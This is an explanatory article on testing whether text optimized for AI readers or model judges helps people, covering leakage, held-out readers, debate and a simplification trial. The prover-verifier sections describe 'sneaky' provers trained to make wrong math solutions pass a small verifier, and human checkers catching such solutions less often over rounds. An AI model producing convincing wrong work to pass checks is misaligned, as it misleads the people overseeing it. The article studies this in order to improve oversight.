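# How to check that text optimized for AI readers also helps human readers

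## What has to be shown when text is optimized for a model reader

Language models now write much of the explanatory text that people read, such as summaries, worked solutions, study notes and simpler versions of difficult documents. Developers often optimize this text by having a second model read it and keeping whatever raises that model's score. Testing on a model takes seconds and costs little, while testing on people requires recruitment, payment and weeks of work. But a high model score does not show that the text helps the people who read it.

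Suppose a company wants study notes on a long, hard court ruling about patent damages. A program writes thirty versions, and a language model uses each one to answer a twenty-question quiz on the ruling. The company keeps the version with the highest quiz score and gives it to law students. Nobody has checked whether students learn more from it than from any of the other twenty-nine.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns the patterns behind its predictions from training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at billions or trillions of examples. The company in the example only selects among finished texts, but it could also train the writing program by reinforcement learning. This procedure gives each output a score, called the reward, and adjusts the program so that high-scoring outputs become more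 likely. If the quiz score were the reward, the program would come to produce whatever kind of notes earns a high score.

Instead of a quiz, some developers use a model judge, a language model instructed to grade a text or pick the better of two, and take its verdict as the reward. A quiz measures what a model can do with the text, but a text can get a favorable verdict without helping any reader answer a question.

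A model-optimized artifact is a text that someone has written, selected or trained so that a language model reading it performs better or judges it more favorably. The reader model is the model that receives the artifact and then answers questions, does a task or makes a judgment.

Working systems follow the same pattern. In *Less Is More* (2025), one model writes a summary, a second model with fixed weights uses it to answer a question, and the reward depends on how well that answer matches the known one. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) also rewards summaries for a reader model's accuracy, but penalizes length. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) rewards an explanation for raising the probability that a student model assigns to the correct solution. Those explanations are meant for training other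 models, so a model's score is a sensible measure there.

A model's score is a less reliable guide when the text is meant for people. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) optimizes worksheets for schoolchildren, using as the reward a model's prediction of how a pupil described to it would score on a later test.

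### Gains and comparison texts

A quiz score of 76 percent means little by itself, because the reader might have scored 70 percent without the notes. Model gain is the reader model's score with the artifact minus its score with a stated comparison text or no text. Human gain is the same difference measured on people. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a difference of this kind for explanations of a model's behavior, subtracting the score a reader gets from the question alone.

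The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of new questions about the ruling that readers answered correctly with no text, with a plain summary of the same length as the notes, and with the selected notes.

| Reader | No text | Plain summary | Selected notes | Gain over plain summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model | 45 | 61 | 76 | 15 |
| People | 38 | 58 | 60 | 2 |

Students score 22 points higher with the company's notes than with no text, so the company could truthfully advertise that its notes help students. But the plain summary alone raises their scores by 20 points. Selecting for the model's score added 15 points for the model and 2 for people. Anyone who claims that the optimization helped needs to compare the optimized notes with the plain summary or something like it.

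Even the 2-point gain is uncertain. If 200 people read each text and individual scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, the standard error of the difference is 18 × √(2/200), or 1.8 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.5 to 5.5. Such a trial cannot distinguish a small benefit from none, though it does rule out a human gain anywhere near 15 points.

The company has used the model's quiz score as a surrogate, an easily obtained measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a US medical glossary, uses "surrogate endpoint" for something that a clinical trial measures in place of the patient's well-being, functioning or survival. A surrogate still under evaluation is a "candidate". It becomes "reasonably likely" when it has a strong rationale but too little clinical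 data, and "validated" once clinical data give strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit.

That last requirement is about effects, so correlation is not enough to meet it. In the invented table, the model's scores and the human scores rise together from column to column, so their rankings agree perfectly, yet the model's final 15-point gain comes with almost no gain for people. Without human data, a model's quiz score is at best a candidate surrogate for human scores. Using it as a training reward requires further evidence, because training pushes the score well beyond the range in which anyone has compared it with human scores.

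### Answer leakage

A model's score can also rise through answer leakage, where the artifact states or gives away the answer and the model doesn't need to understand anything. Leakage is hard to delimit in study notes, because they are supposed to contain facts that a quiz may ask for. It is clearer when a question requires a calculation and the notes print the result.

Cetin and colleagues designed their reward to guard against leakage. An explanation that merely repeated the solution would make the solution more probable to the student model, so they subtract a penalty for steps to which that model assigns low probability given only the question and the preceding steps. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, take the simpler precaution of having a separate model delete explicit answers from a piece of reasoning before another model receives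 it.

Hase and colleagues measure leakage directly by giving the reader the explanation without the question. If the reader still produces the right answer, they class that item as leaking. They then compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items and average the two figures. In the invented case, suppose the notes leak on 80 percent of the questions, and the model gains 18 points on those questions and 3 on the rest. The overall gain is 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 3 = 15 points, while the average of the two groups' gains is 10.5. The separate figures show that the notes help little when they don't leak the answer.

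Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since human explanations often leak too. Quizzing people does not remove the problem either, because a student can copy a printed result as easily as a model can. Questions that require the reader to apply the ruling to new facts are a better check.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

A high model score may be used to support three separate claims: that the text helps the model it was optimized for, that it helps other models, and that it helps people. The first claim doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third.

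Even the claim about the original model needs a fresh test. Suppose that all thirty versions of the notes are equally good, that the model has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and that the results are independent. Each version would average 12 correct answers out of 20, but the best of the thirty would average about 16. The company would record a gain of about 20 percentage points that was due entirely to chance. It can avoid this error by scoring the winner again on questions that were not used to choose it.

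New questions on the same material may still be too similar to the old ones. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out that an optimizer with access to the questions can write their answers into the text, and they use only topics in the final test that did not appear during the search. In one run in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), performance improved on the selection questions but fell on new ones.

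To show that the text helps other models, a developer needs held-out readers, which are models that played no part in producing or selecting it. They should also differ in training lineage (the base model, data and teacher models behind each one). Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so two products from different companies may share a teacher and its habits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) makes explicit that the benefit depends on the reader and proposes averaging it over many possible student models. The choice of models for such a panel matters as much as their number because their votes are not independent, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) stresses for model judges.

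Showing that the text helps people requires testing people, preferably its intended readers. Researchers randomly assign them to read either the optimized text or the comparison text, then give everyone the same test. It can be a comprehension test, which asks questions with known answers, or a task-performance test, which records accuracy, time or errors on a real task. Ratings don't measure comprehension or performance. He-Yueya and colleagues, for example, asked teachers to compare the worksheets, which checked the model's judgments against professional opinion but did not measure what pupils learned.

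If the text also works for other models, it is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model. It could still have features that suit language models in general but suit people badly, and there are good reasons to expect some.

### Why models and people differ as readers

The plainest difference between models and people is memory. A model can have the whole text available while it answers, so a definition on the first page may still be useful to it on the ninth. A person keeps only a few new items in mind, forgets the definition and has to turn back. People also read more slowly. Ten extra pages take a model a moment to process, but a student needs half an hour to read them and has less attention left for the important page. A quiz score that ignores reading time will not show this difference.

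Model and human readers also differ in background knowledge. Notes that name a doctrine without explaining it may be enough for a model trained on many accounts of that doctrine, but a first-year student learns nothing from the name. Telling the model to answer as a novice may not help. He-Yueya and colleagues found that the models of the time, when asked to play a pupil, often failed to keep to the pupil's limited knowledge and answered perfectly.

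Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* that complete syntax, connecting words and a coherent narrative help people follow, remember and disambiguate a text, but take up space that a model may not need. A model can often work with abbreviations, symbols and fragments of several languages. An optimization objective that penalizes every word and doesn't reward readability therefore favors removing the features that human readers rely on.

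Researchers use five tools to check whether such differences matter in a given case. Human tests detect gains that appear in models but not in people. Held-out readers detect gains that depend on one model or its close relatives. Paraphrase controls reword the text but keep its content, to detect gains that depend on exact wording. Re-styling controls change or equalize length, format or tone, to detect gains that come from length or style. Disagreement reports compare model and human results on the same items and give the size, direction and location of the differences, which an average can hide. For example, a human gain of 2 points could be a gain of 10 on half the questions and a loss of 6 on the other half, and whoever edits the notes would want to know which questions got worse.

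## Solutions and arguments optimized for model judges and tested on people

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large language model to write math solutions that a much smaller model could check, and then asked people to check them. The researchers wanted the solutions to be "legible", meaning that a reader can easily spot any error. They used a small model instead of human readers for training because human feedback is scarce and may not keep up as models improve.

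The experiments used grade-school word problems with known answers. In one, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. A solution gives the steps (3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45) and ends with the father's age. A program can compare that age with the known answer, but a person who has only the solution needs to check the steps.

The simplest way to train a model on such problems is to reward every correct final answer. When Kirchner and colleagues did this, the model solved many more problems, but its solutions got longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. The reward depended only on the answer, so unclear writing did not lower it.

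### The prover-verifier game

To keep the solutions readable, the researchers adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021 and tried in toy settings. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A small model, the verifier, scores each solution to estimate whether its answer is correct. The researchers instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

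The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness, which are defined by the score from 0 to 1 that the verifier gives each solution. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of those solutions a 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a 0 to every wrong solution that any prover from the same model family could write. Both are necessary. A verifier that accepted everything would accept every correct solution, but its approval wouldn't show that a solution was correct.

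Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the prover could be any function, the two properties hold exactly when the game is in a certain kind of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to its scoring first, the prover responds as well as it can, and neither can do better by changing. Real language models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the researchers measure how often the helpful prover is right and accepted, and how hard it is to find wrong solutions with high scores.

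In each round of training, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions higher than wrong solutions to the same problem. The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning on the other half of the problems. For the next round, they reset both models to their original state and add the prover's latest solutions to the verifier's training data. If a trick got a wrong solution a high score in one round, the verifier trains on that solution, labeled as wrong, in the next, so the trick stops working.

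The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. Suppose a correct solution scores 3 points above average and a wrong one scores 1 point above. In the helpful role, the prover earns 3 for the correct solution and −1 for the wrong one. In the sneaky role, it earns −3 and 1. Any solution that scores below average earns −1 in either role. The helpful prover therefore loses a point when its answer is correct but its solution is unconvincing, which pushes it to write for the verifier.

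The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit the assigned role. It worked less well, and they suspect the verifier had learned to recognize style. If helpful and sneaky solutions look different, a verifier can separate right from wrong without checking any arithmetic. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart. Under the main reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. Under the correctness-first reward, the roles stayed easy to separate throughout. This check needs no human readers, so researchers can use it before a human test to catch a model judge that rewards style.

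### What 75 people could check

For the main human test, the researchers gave 75 paid contractors solutions to problems that the models had not trained on. The solutions came from the starting model, from two stages of the correctness-only training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round of the game. Contractors had 45 seconds to mark each solution as correct or incorrect. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper and had to guess if time ran out. The researchers assigned solutions at random but gave each person a balance of correct and incorrect ones from every version of the model. Contractors worked for at most four hours and never learned whether their judgments were right. After dropping four people whose results were statistically indistinguishable from chance, the researchers reported 15,983 judgments.

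The test needed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions because the model improved during training. If correct solutions had appeared as often as the model produced them, a contractor who marked everything "correct" would have seemed to get better at checking with every round. In a balanced test, that contractor always scores 50 percent. Dropping the four weakest contractors probably did little harm to the comparison, since each had judged every version of the model.

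The test also left out problems that the model always or never solved, because the researchers needed both correct and incorrect solutions to each problem. In each round, this excluded about a third of the problems, even after 128 attempts at each. The set of remaining problems may have changed slightly between rounds as the model improved, which could account for part of any change in human accuracy.

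The contractors could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions by the starting model. After the model was trained only for correctness, they became less accurate and slower, especially on problems the model often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a short account for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. When the model was trained with the game, the contractors' accuracy rose and their checking time fell over successive rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's. Kirchner and colleagues plot these accuracies without printing the figures, so the size of the changes is hard to state exactly.

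Whether the game helped human readers depends on what its solutions are compared with. They were clearly easier to check than solutions from a model trained only for correctness, but only about as easy to check as the starting model's. The game therefore made the model better at math without making its solutions harder to check. That is useful, but it is a smaller claim than saying that training against a model made the text clearer.

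The game also raised accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone, according to OpenAI. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60 percent for the game and 80 percent for correctness-only training, which would place the starting model near 40 percent. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

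A balanced test doesn't show whether making solutions easier to check is worth the loss in model accuracy. Suppose a person checks solutions to 100 problems and uses only those that seem correct. The model accuracies below come from Kim and Lee. The human accuracies are invented. We assume 85 percent for the game's solutions and 70 percent for correctness-only solutions, which makes the human error rate twice as high for correctness-only solutions.

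| Per 100 problems | Trained with the game | Trained for correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions written | 60 | 80 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 51 | 56 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 89% | 90% |

In this example, the more legible model's solutions are easier to check but contain more mistakes, so the person accepts as many wrong answers from it as from the less legible model. The person also gets more right answers from the less legible model. The result would change on harder problems, where models make more mistakes and where the contractors had the most trouble with correctness-only solutions. It would also change if one undetected error were very harmful and the person could check for longer. A developer who wants to know whether people are better off needs the model's real error rate as well as the balanced accuracy.

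### The pilot study and the misleading solutions

Before the main test, the researchers ran a pilot with 10 contractors and a limit of one minute per solution. The contractors judged the rounds of solutions in order, starting with round 0, over about a month. This order makes the results hard to interpret, because changes in accuracy could come from the contractors as well as the solutions. The contractors may have learned the typical mistakes, which would raise their accuracy in later rounds, or become tired or bored, which would lower it.

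Suppose people judge four rounds of solutions in order, one round a week. Without fatigue they would catch 80 percent of the wrong solutions in every round, but fatigue lowers that by 3 percentage points each week. They would catch 80, 77, 74 and 71 percent, and the errors would seem to have become harder to find. If the errors really did become harder to find, lowering the results by 3 points a week, and practice raised them by the same amount, the results would stay flat and hide the change.

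The main test guards against this by presenting solutions from all rounds in random order, so that fatigue lowers accuracy for every round about equally. The four-hour limit reduces fatigue, and withholding the right answers slows learning. None of these precautions takes much effort. A researcher who has to test rounds as they become available can include some solutions from an earlier round in every session and check whether accuracy on those changes over time.

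Kirchner and colleagues identify three published plots that are based on the pilot. The first shows human accuracy on sneaky solutions by round. The second covers a training run in which the verifier was as large as the prover, and the third covers a version of the game in which the verifier's score was the only reward.

The plot on sneaky solutions is the most important of the three. In the pilot, people caught a comparatively high share of the misleading solutions, but that share fell from round to round. The abstract reports this decline alongside the rising accuracy on helpful solutions, but doesn't mention the pilot's flaws, which are described in the results and an appendix. The incorrect solutions in the main test were ordinary mistakes, because they came from the starting model, correctness-only training and the helpful prover. The reliable evidence from people therefore covers completeness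 and the detection of ordinary mistakes. The only evidence on soundness, meaning whether people can resist wrong solutions written to pass as correct, comes from the pilot.

Other evidence makes the decline plausible. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 grade small portions of the sneaky solutions. The worst portion of each solution stayed very bad while the average quality rose over the rounds, which suggests that later solutions had a single flaw and were otherwise sound. In samples that OpenAI published for the problem about Shawna's father, a sneaky solution from round 1 claims that 5 × 9 is 36. One from round 3 multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, and is consistent after that. A hurried reader could well miss the second error more often than the first. But GPT-4 belongs to the same family as the prover and the verifier, and a few samples can't replace a human test.

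A real decline would mean that the small verifier and people tend to miss the same errors, which supports using the verifier as a stand-in for people. But it would also mean that wrong solutions with high verifier scores are especially likely to deceive people, so the score would be least useful for catching the errors people are most likely to miss. A modest experiment would settle whether the decline is real by repeating the main test with sneaky solutions from all rounds mixed in at random.

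### What the timed test leaves open

The 45-second time limit makes it hard to say why correctness-only solutions were difficult to check. These solutions were long, and a person may not finish reading a long solution in that time, however clear it is. They also became unintelligible, which would make them hard to check at any length. A re-styling control could separate the two explanations. An editor or a program could cut each correctness-only solution down to one way of solving the problem, and contractors could then judge the shortened version. If their accuracy recovered, a length penalty during training might provide much of the game's benefit.

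Kirchner and colleagues mention that they also did not compare the game with correctness-only training stopped early, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were still readable. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The game's final model solves about 60 percent of the problems, so the natural comparison is with a correctness-only model stopped at the same accuracy. If people can check that model's solutions equally well, the game has no advantage over stopping early.

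The time limit also stands in for a difference in ability, since the long-term purpose of this research is to help people check models that know more than they do. Adults can usually solve grade-school word problems without help, so the contractors were at a disadvantage only because they were in a hurry. Someone in a hurry wants a short solution, but someone who lacks the knowledge to follow it may need definitions and reasons that make it longer. Kirchner and colleagues also used only one dataset, and they describe its problems as relatively easy and the solutions as quite standardized.

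Helping people check a solution is also only one way to help them. A student who can confirm in 45 seconds that a solution is right may still be unable to solve the next problem. The contractors took a task-performance test, and their results are weak evidence of how they would have done on a comprehension test or how much they would have learned. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under a time limit is one of many possible measures of legibility.

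The provers and verifiers all came from the GPT-4 family, so the experiment included no held-out model from another training lineage. It used people as the held-out readers, which is the stronger test of whether the text helps humans. But in the main test, people read solutions from only one pairing of prover and verifier, and the outcome of the game depended heavily on which models were paired.

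The researchers measure a verifier's size by the computation used in its original training, relative to the prover's. Training went similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak, nearly unreadable solutions. One sample repeatedly promises to introduce useful notation, then gives the age of Shawna's father as 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly, and the verifier didn't become harder to exploit over the rounds.

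Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover the same size as its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures at both sizes. Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were more robust. When they trained new provers solely to get wrong solutions accepted, none succeeded after the first round against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Some attacks worked until round 4 against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation.

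The main human test used the verifier that was a thousandth of the prover's size. It doesn't show whether the more robust verifier would also have led to text that people check better, or whether the same range of verifier sizes is useful for other subjects. A team that applies the method to contracts or medical notes would have to find a suitable size again and confirm it with human readers.

### Debaters selected by a model judge

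Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, optimized arguments for a model's approval and then tested them on human judges. Two copies of a language model debate which of two answers to a question about a science-fiction story is correct. The debaters can see the story, but the judge, a person or another model, cannot and must choose an answer after three rounds. Debaters can quote the story, and a program marks each quotation that matches the text.

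The arguments are selected much like the study notes in the invented example about the court ruling. At each turn, a debater produces 16 versions of its argument. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, reads each version next to a stock reply from the opponent. The debate uses the version that makes GPT-4-Turbo most likely to choose that debater's side. Arguments for the right and wrong answers are selected in the same way, without regard to which answer is correct.

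Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, so the results describe careful, practiced readers. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and weren't told whether they were right. Some verdicts followed a debate, and others followed a "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, equally likely to be right or wrong, and a judge can question it. In a later experiment with different questions, people chose between the answers without seeing any arguments. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

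| What the judge saw | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 60 | 48 |
| One model arguing for one answer | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

The human judges did better than the models in every row, and both did best after a debate. Khan and colleagues had noticed that model judges favor longer arguments even when those are worse, so they limited debaters to 150 words per argument and single advisers to 300. The judge read about the same amount of text either way, so length can't explain the advantage of debate. Kirchner and colleagues did not control for length in this way.

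But the table compares formats, and the arguments in both had gone through selection, so it can't show whether selecting arguments for a model's approval helped people. Khan and colleagues varied the selection directly, using model judges. In debates, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. In consultancy, stronger selection helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the correct one, and the judges' accuracy fell.

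The human evidence on selection is much weaker. Khan and colleagues used no selection in their first preliminary experiment. Human accuracy after non-interactive debates was between 86 and 92 percent in all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, including that one. People were thus at least 86 percent accurate without selection, compared with 88 percent in the final test. The questions, prompts, models and word limits also changed between experiments, which could have hidden a small benefit from selection, but a large one is unlikely.

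Khan and colleagues also tested debaters built on weaker models, and people judged those debates less accurately. These debaters differed from the earlier ones in both the underlying model and the amount of selection, and the experiment began two months after the first one. Fatigue could explain part of the drop, although practice should have raised accuracy.

Khan and colleagues conclude from the results of weaker debaters that people and models differ in what persuades them. They rate each debater by how often it wins before model judges, using the Elo scale from chess. Two of the weaker debaters were 139 points apart, which means that model judges would prefer the stronger one about 69 percent of the time, but the two produced very similar results with people. Differences between models also affected the benefit of selecting arguments. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge improved less when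 a different version of GPT-4 selected the arguments.

In the math experiment, as Kirchner and colleagues point out, the reader sees one solution at a time, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. They guard against persuasive wrong solutions by using the known answers in the reward. When they rewarded the verifier's score alone, human accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds, though that result comes from the flawed pilot. The helpful and sneaky roles' rewards both require known answers, so a developer could use neither in the many subjects where people want explanations but no list of known answers exists.

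More recent experiments also suggest that readers have little protection against false claims when they don't see an opponent's reply. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examines conversations in which a language model argues for a true or a false claim. When people had little confidence in their own answer, the model persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. Someone who consults an explanation because they are unsure is therefore more vulnerable. The experiments tested people, but they studied persuasion in conversation and didn't repeat the timed checking test or the debates.

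### Separating the solver from the explainer

In February 2026 Kim and Lee proposed a way to avoid the legibility tax. They train one model, the solver, only to produce correct answers. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator tries to make wrong answers convincing.

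Kim and Lee define completeness differently from Kirchner and colleagues, who require the prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct solutions, since a model can fail on some problems and still write checkable solutions to others. This separates the ability to solve problems from the ability to explain the solutions, which makes each easier to measure.

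The solver answered 57.0 percent of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the solver and translator together answered 56.9 percent correctly. A model that Kim and Lee trained with a version of the ordinary game reached 22.3 percent. That gap is much wider than the one in OpenAI's experiment, and the models were much smaller. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score, so the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage.

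They used Llama 2 for the solver and translator and Qwen2 for the verifier. Because the verifier came from a different model family, the translator is less likely to have just exploited quirks the two models share. But they ran no human experiments. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and they include samples. Shorter text might well help a person who has only 45 seconds, but it could also leave out a step that a less hurried reader needs.

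A human test of the translator would need to include wrong answers, because the solver gets 43 percent of the problems wrong and the translator's task is to keep the solver's answer and present it clearly. A clear presentation might make the faulty step easier for people to notice or make it more convincing, and we can't tell which from the verifier's score. Contractors could judge the solver's original solutions and the translated ones in random order, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The test would measure whether they accept fewer wrong answers after translation.

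## A randomized comprehension trial of AI-simplified text

In May 2025, Google published a much larger human test than OpenAI's, with several thousand participants. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, by Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, describes a system that rewrites difficult passages in plainer English while trying to keep all of their information. The researchers refined the system using scores from other language models, then gave people either the original passages or the rewrites and tested how well they understood what they read.

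The simplifier is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model that works from a prompt (written instructions). The researchers improved the prompt over 824 rounds, using 123 texts of about 62 words each, and didn't retrain the model. In each round, the simplifier rewrote the texts, other Gemini models scored the rewrites, and another Gemini model used the results to propose a better prompt. The researchers stopped when the scores no longer improved, then chose one of the best prompts by hand and added four examples.

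One model scored readability from 1 to 10, using instructions the researchers had adjusted to match human ratings of 129 pairs of original and simplified texts. They didn't want to rely on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates a school grade from sentence and word length. In Google's announcement, *Making complex text understandable*, Ardila and Kakarmath (2025) report that the model agreed with human ratings better than the formula did. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), five language models also matched human judgments of readability better than eight traditional formulas did. But people can still misunderstand a text they judge to be readable.

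Another model scored fidelity. It split the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the rewrite, and listed anything the rewrite had added. A false addition counted for 4 penalty points, a missing claim for 2 and a lost detail for 1, with similar penalties for distorted claims. The researchers divided the total by 10 and subtracted the result from the readability score.

These weights penalize errors only lightly. Suppose a new prompt raises average readability by 1 point but adds two false statements to every text. The penalty is (4 + 4) / 10, or 0.8, so the new prompt still scores 0.2 higher than the old one. The researchers set the weights using their own judgment of how serious each error was. The score alone would not have prevented such a trade-off, though it may never have occurred with the final prompt.

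The rewrites count as model-optimized because the researchers kept the prompts whose output Gemini models scored highly. The optimization was less direct than in the study-notes example, since the loop selected a prompt rather than each finished text. People also had some influence through the readability ratings and three pilot studies that guided development. Every model in the loop was a Gemini model, so people were the only held-out readers.

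### The trial and its results

The trial used 31 passages from six subject areas: biomedical research articles from PubMed, literature and philosophy, aerospace and computer science, biology, law, and finance. The passages included part of a rental contract, tax rules and the opening of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. Each passage had two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

Participants were adults who spoke English as a native or primary language and reported no educational background in the subject they would read about. Each person read all the passages in one subject. The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups, which differed in whether they saw the original text, the simplified version or both, and in whether they could still see the text while answering. The researchers report 4,563 participants, but their table of participants by subject adds up to 4,813, which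 also fits the 49,582 answers they collected.

The researchers chose short passages and multiple-choice questions based on pilot studies. People who can see a long text while answering questions may search it for answers instead of trying to understand it. When the researchers asked for written answers, many were too brief to assess, perhaps because paid survey participants want to finish quickly.

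People who kept the text in view answered 44.3 percent of questions correctly with the original and 48.2 percent with the simplified version. Random guessing would give 20 percent. The table shows the gains in percentage points. The participant numbers cover all six groups, so each comparison between original and simplified text uses about a third of the participants.

| Subject | Texts | Participants | Gain | 95% interval |
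|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 31 | 4,813 | 3.9 | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| PubMed | 5 | 783 | 14.6 | 8.7 to 20.6 |
| Finance | 7 | 772 | 5.5 | in a chart only |
| Aerospace and computer science | 4 | 817 | 3.8 | in a chart only |
| Law | 5 | 806 | 3.5 | in a chart only |
| Biology, literature and philosophy | 10 | 1,635 | in a chart only | in a chart only |

If the overall figure is an average over participants, the missing gains, for biology and for literature and philosophy, must together have averaged about −2 points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but it means that simplification produced no visible benefit in a third of the sample. The five PubMed passages account for about 60 percent of the overall gain. In the other five subjects combined, the gain was about 1.8 points, with an interval of roughly −0.8 to 4.4.

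Guidroz and colleagues call the gains in finance, law, and aerospace and computer science significant. That is surprising, because the PubMed interval extends about 6 points on either side of the estimate and the other subjects had similar numbers of participants. Intervals around their gains of 3.5 to 5.5 points would include zero unless scores in those subjects varied much less from person to person.

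People who answered without the text in view scored up to about 9 points lower, whichever version they had read. Simplification still raised scores by about 4 points overall, so the gain didn't depend on being able to look back at the text.

The groups that saw both versions are closest to how people use the product, but the researchers show these groups' results only in supplementary charts. Google released the system as Simplify, a feature in its iOS app that lets a reader select a difficult passage on a web page and get a simpler version without leaving the page.

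### Confidence and workload

Confidence rose more consistently than accuracy. On a scale from −2 to 2, people who read the simplified text were 0.24 points more confident in their answers (interval 0.21 to 0.27). The increase was significant in five of the six subjects, including biology and literature/philosophy, where accuracy on average did not improve. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

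Many studies of simplified text would miss this difference because they measure only impressions. The main outcomes in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, were ratings and readability scores. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized experiments, but their stated aim was to test perceived understanding.

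The Google trial also measured workload with what the researchers call a simplified NASA Task Load Index. The full index is a standard questionnaire covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. The trial replaced it with one question about how easy or difficult it was to answer the two preceding questions. People who read the simplified text rated answering them 0.33 points easier, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.38.

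That question measures how hard people found the quiz, not how hard they worked to read the text. Someone who misunderstood the passage and confidently chose a wrong answer would also call the quiz easy. A single question also can't separate mental effort from frustration or time pressure. Ardila and Kakarmath's claim that simplification "reduces cognitive load" is therefore less well supported than their claim about comprehension.

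Reading time is a more direct measure of effort. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) uses eye-tracking recordings of people reading original and simplified news articles. Simplification reduced the time spent looking at each word by 12 milliseconds for native English speakers and 32 milliseconds for people reading English as a second language. Reading speed rose significantly for 42 percent of the native speakers and 69 percent of the second-language readers.

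Time per word can still mislead if the rewrite is longer. In the Google trial, one PubMed passage about lung disease grew from 90 to 115 words because the simplifier added definitions. If a person spent 250 milliseconds per word on the original and 238 on the rewrite, the original would take 22.5 seconds and the rewrite 27.4, even though they read each word of the rewrite faster. Researchers should record the time for the whole passage alongside the number of correct answers.

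### What makes a comprehension test valid

A comprehension test of simplified text needs questions written from the original. Someone who writes questions from the rewrite can't ask about anything it left out, so a system could score better by deleting the hard parts. In the Google trial, the question writers worked only from the originals, without having seen the rewrites, and at least two researchers reviewed each question.

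Two questions per passage leave most of the content untested. The original passage on lung disease calls a condition "increasingly recognized", which the simplifier changed to "becoming more common". Doctors can recognize a disease more often without more people having it, so the rewrite changed the meaning. Neither question about the passage tests for this error, and one of them had the largest gain in the trial.

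Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, let readers mark a question as unanswerable from the text. They tested human rewrites and the output of nine automatic systems with 180 questions about news articles. Even with the best of the systems trained on example simplifications, readers marked at least 14 percent of the questions as unanswerable. The Google trial had no such option, so people who read a rewrite that omitted the relevant fact had to guess, with a one-in-five chance of being right.

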